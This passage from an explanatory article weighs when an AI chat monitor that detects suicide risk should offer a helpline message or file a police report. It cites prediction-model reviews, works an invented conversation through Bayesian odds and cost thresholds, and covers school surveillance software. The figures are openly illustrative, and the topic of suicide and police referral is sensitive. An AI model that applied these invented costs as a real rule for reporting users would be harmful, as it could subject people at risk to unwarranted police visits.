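| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They conclude that the programs are too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment, and recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed.

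Other reviews report better results. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* gives an average precision of 41% across 46 papers. But it also covers suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide. Spittal and colleagues also warn that many studies inflate precision by using samples in which half the people are true cases. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) identifies five models that performed well on new data, but even a good model has low precision when the outcome is rare enough.

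A conversational monitor has an easier task in some respects, because it reads what the person is saying now and doesn't have to predict a death to be right. Someone who describes a suicide plan and survives the year still needed help, so offering it was not a mistake. But a police report is justified by the risk that the person will soon die or kill someone, so the figures for actual deaths are the better guide there.

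### A helpline at turn 3, the police never

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant about poor sleep, then about losing a job, and writes at turn 3 that some days nothing seems worth the effort. Before the chat ends at turn 12, the user describes being exhausted and mentions giving away a guitar, but denies having a plan.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, and that the first three turns are ten times as likely to come from a person at risk as from a benign user. The odds that the user is at risk then rise from 15 to 9,985 to 150 to 9,985, a probability of 1.5%. If the whole conversation is 200 times as likely to come from a person at risk, the odds reach 3,000 to 9,985, or 23%. These figures are invented, as are the costs in the next table, which are in arbitrary units.

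| | Helpline message | Police report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | 1 | 5,000 |
| Harm prevented for a person at risk (M) | 99 | 5,000 |
| Threshold, F ÷ (F + M) | 1% | 50% |
| Turn 3, p = 1.5% | Act | Wait |
| Turn 12, p = 23% | Act | Wait |

By turn 3, the monitor's estimate of the risk, based on the evidence so far, is high enough to justify a helpline message, but it is never high enough to justify a police report. If both actions used the same threshold, the monitor would either withhold the message or report the person to the police without enough evidence.

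Both results depend on how much harm each action is assumed to prevent and cause. If the message prevented only 9 units of harm, its threshold would be 10%, and the monitor should wait beyond turn 3. The survey results on referrals make a value that low plausible. A report to the police at 23% is justified if a visit to a person at risk prevents more than about 3.3 times the harm that a mistaken visit causes. Many people would rightly say that a life outweighs far more than 3.3 frightening visits.

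But most visits to people at risk would not save a life. Spittal and colleagues use an estimate that 0.5% of psychiatric inpatients die by suicide in the year after they leave hospital. If people correctly reported by a monitor faced the same risk, and a visit prevented half of the deaths, saving one life would take 400 correct reports. If 23% of reports were correct, that would mean about 1,730 visits, about 1,330 of them to people who were not at risk. Some visits would also go wrong. A user who says they will act tonight is in far more danger than the average discharged patient, so the same calculation can favour an immediate report.

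### The case for acting early

The strongest reason to accept false alarms is that a miss may be irreversible, as it was when OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Several clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed knew that a referral could feel like abandonment but still preferred it to a chatbot's own crisis support, which they considered too unpredictable.

School officials in Lawrence make a similar argument, saying that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The school board renewed the contract in 2024 by six votes to one. If two dozen of the 1,200 alerts concerned a real and imminent threat, that would be 2%. Using the figures in the table, a 2% chance justifies a mild response, such as a short talk with a counsellor, but is far too low to justify an arrest.

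Figures for the benefit are hard to trust, though. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from AI surveillance in schools. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, points out that more alerts will not prevent more suicides if a school has too few counsellors. In the formula, a shortage of counsellors lowers M, so such a school should set a higher threshold even for its mildest alerts.
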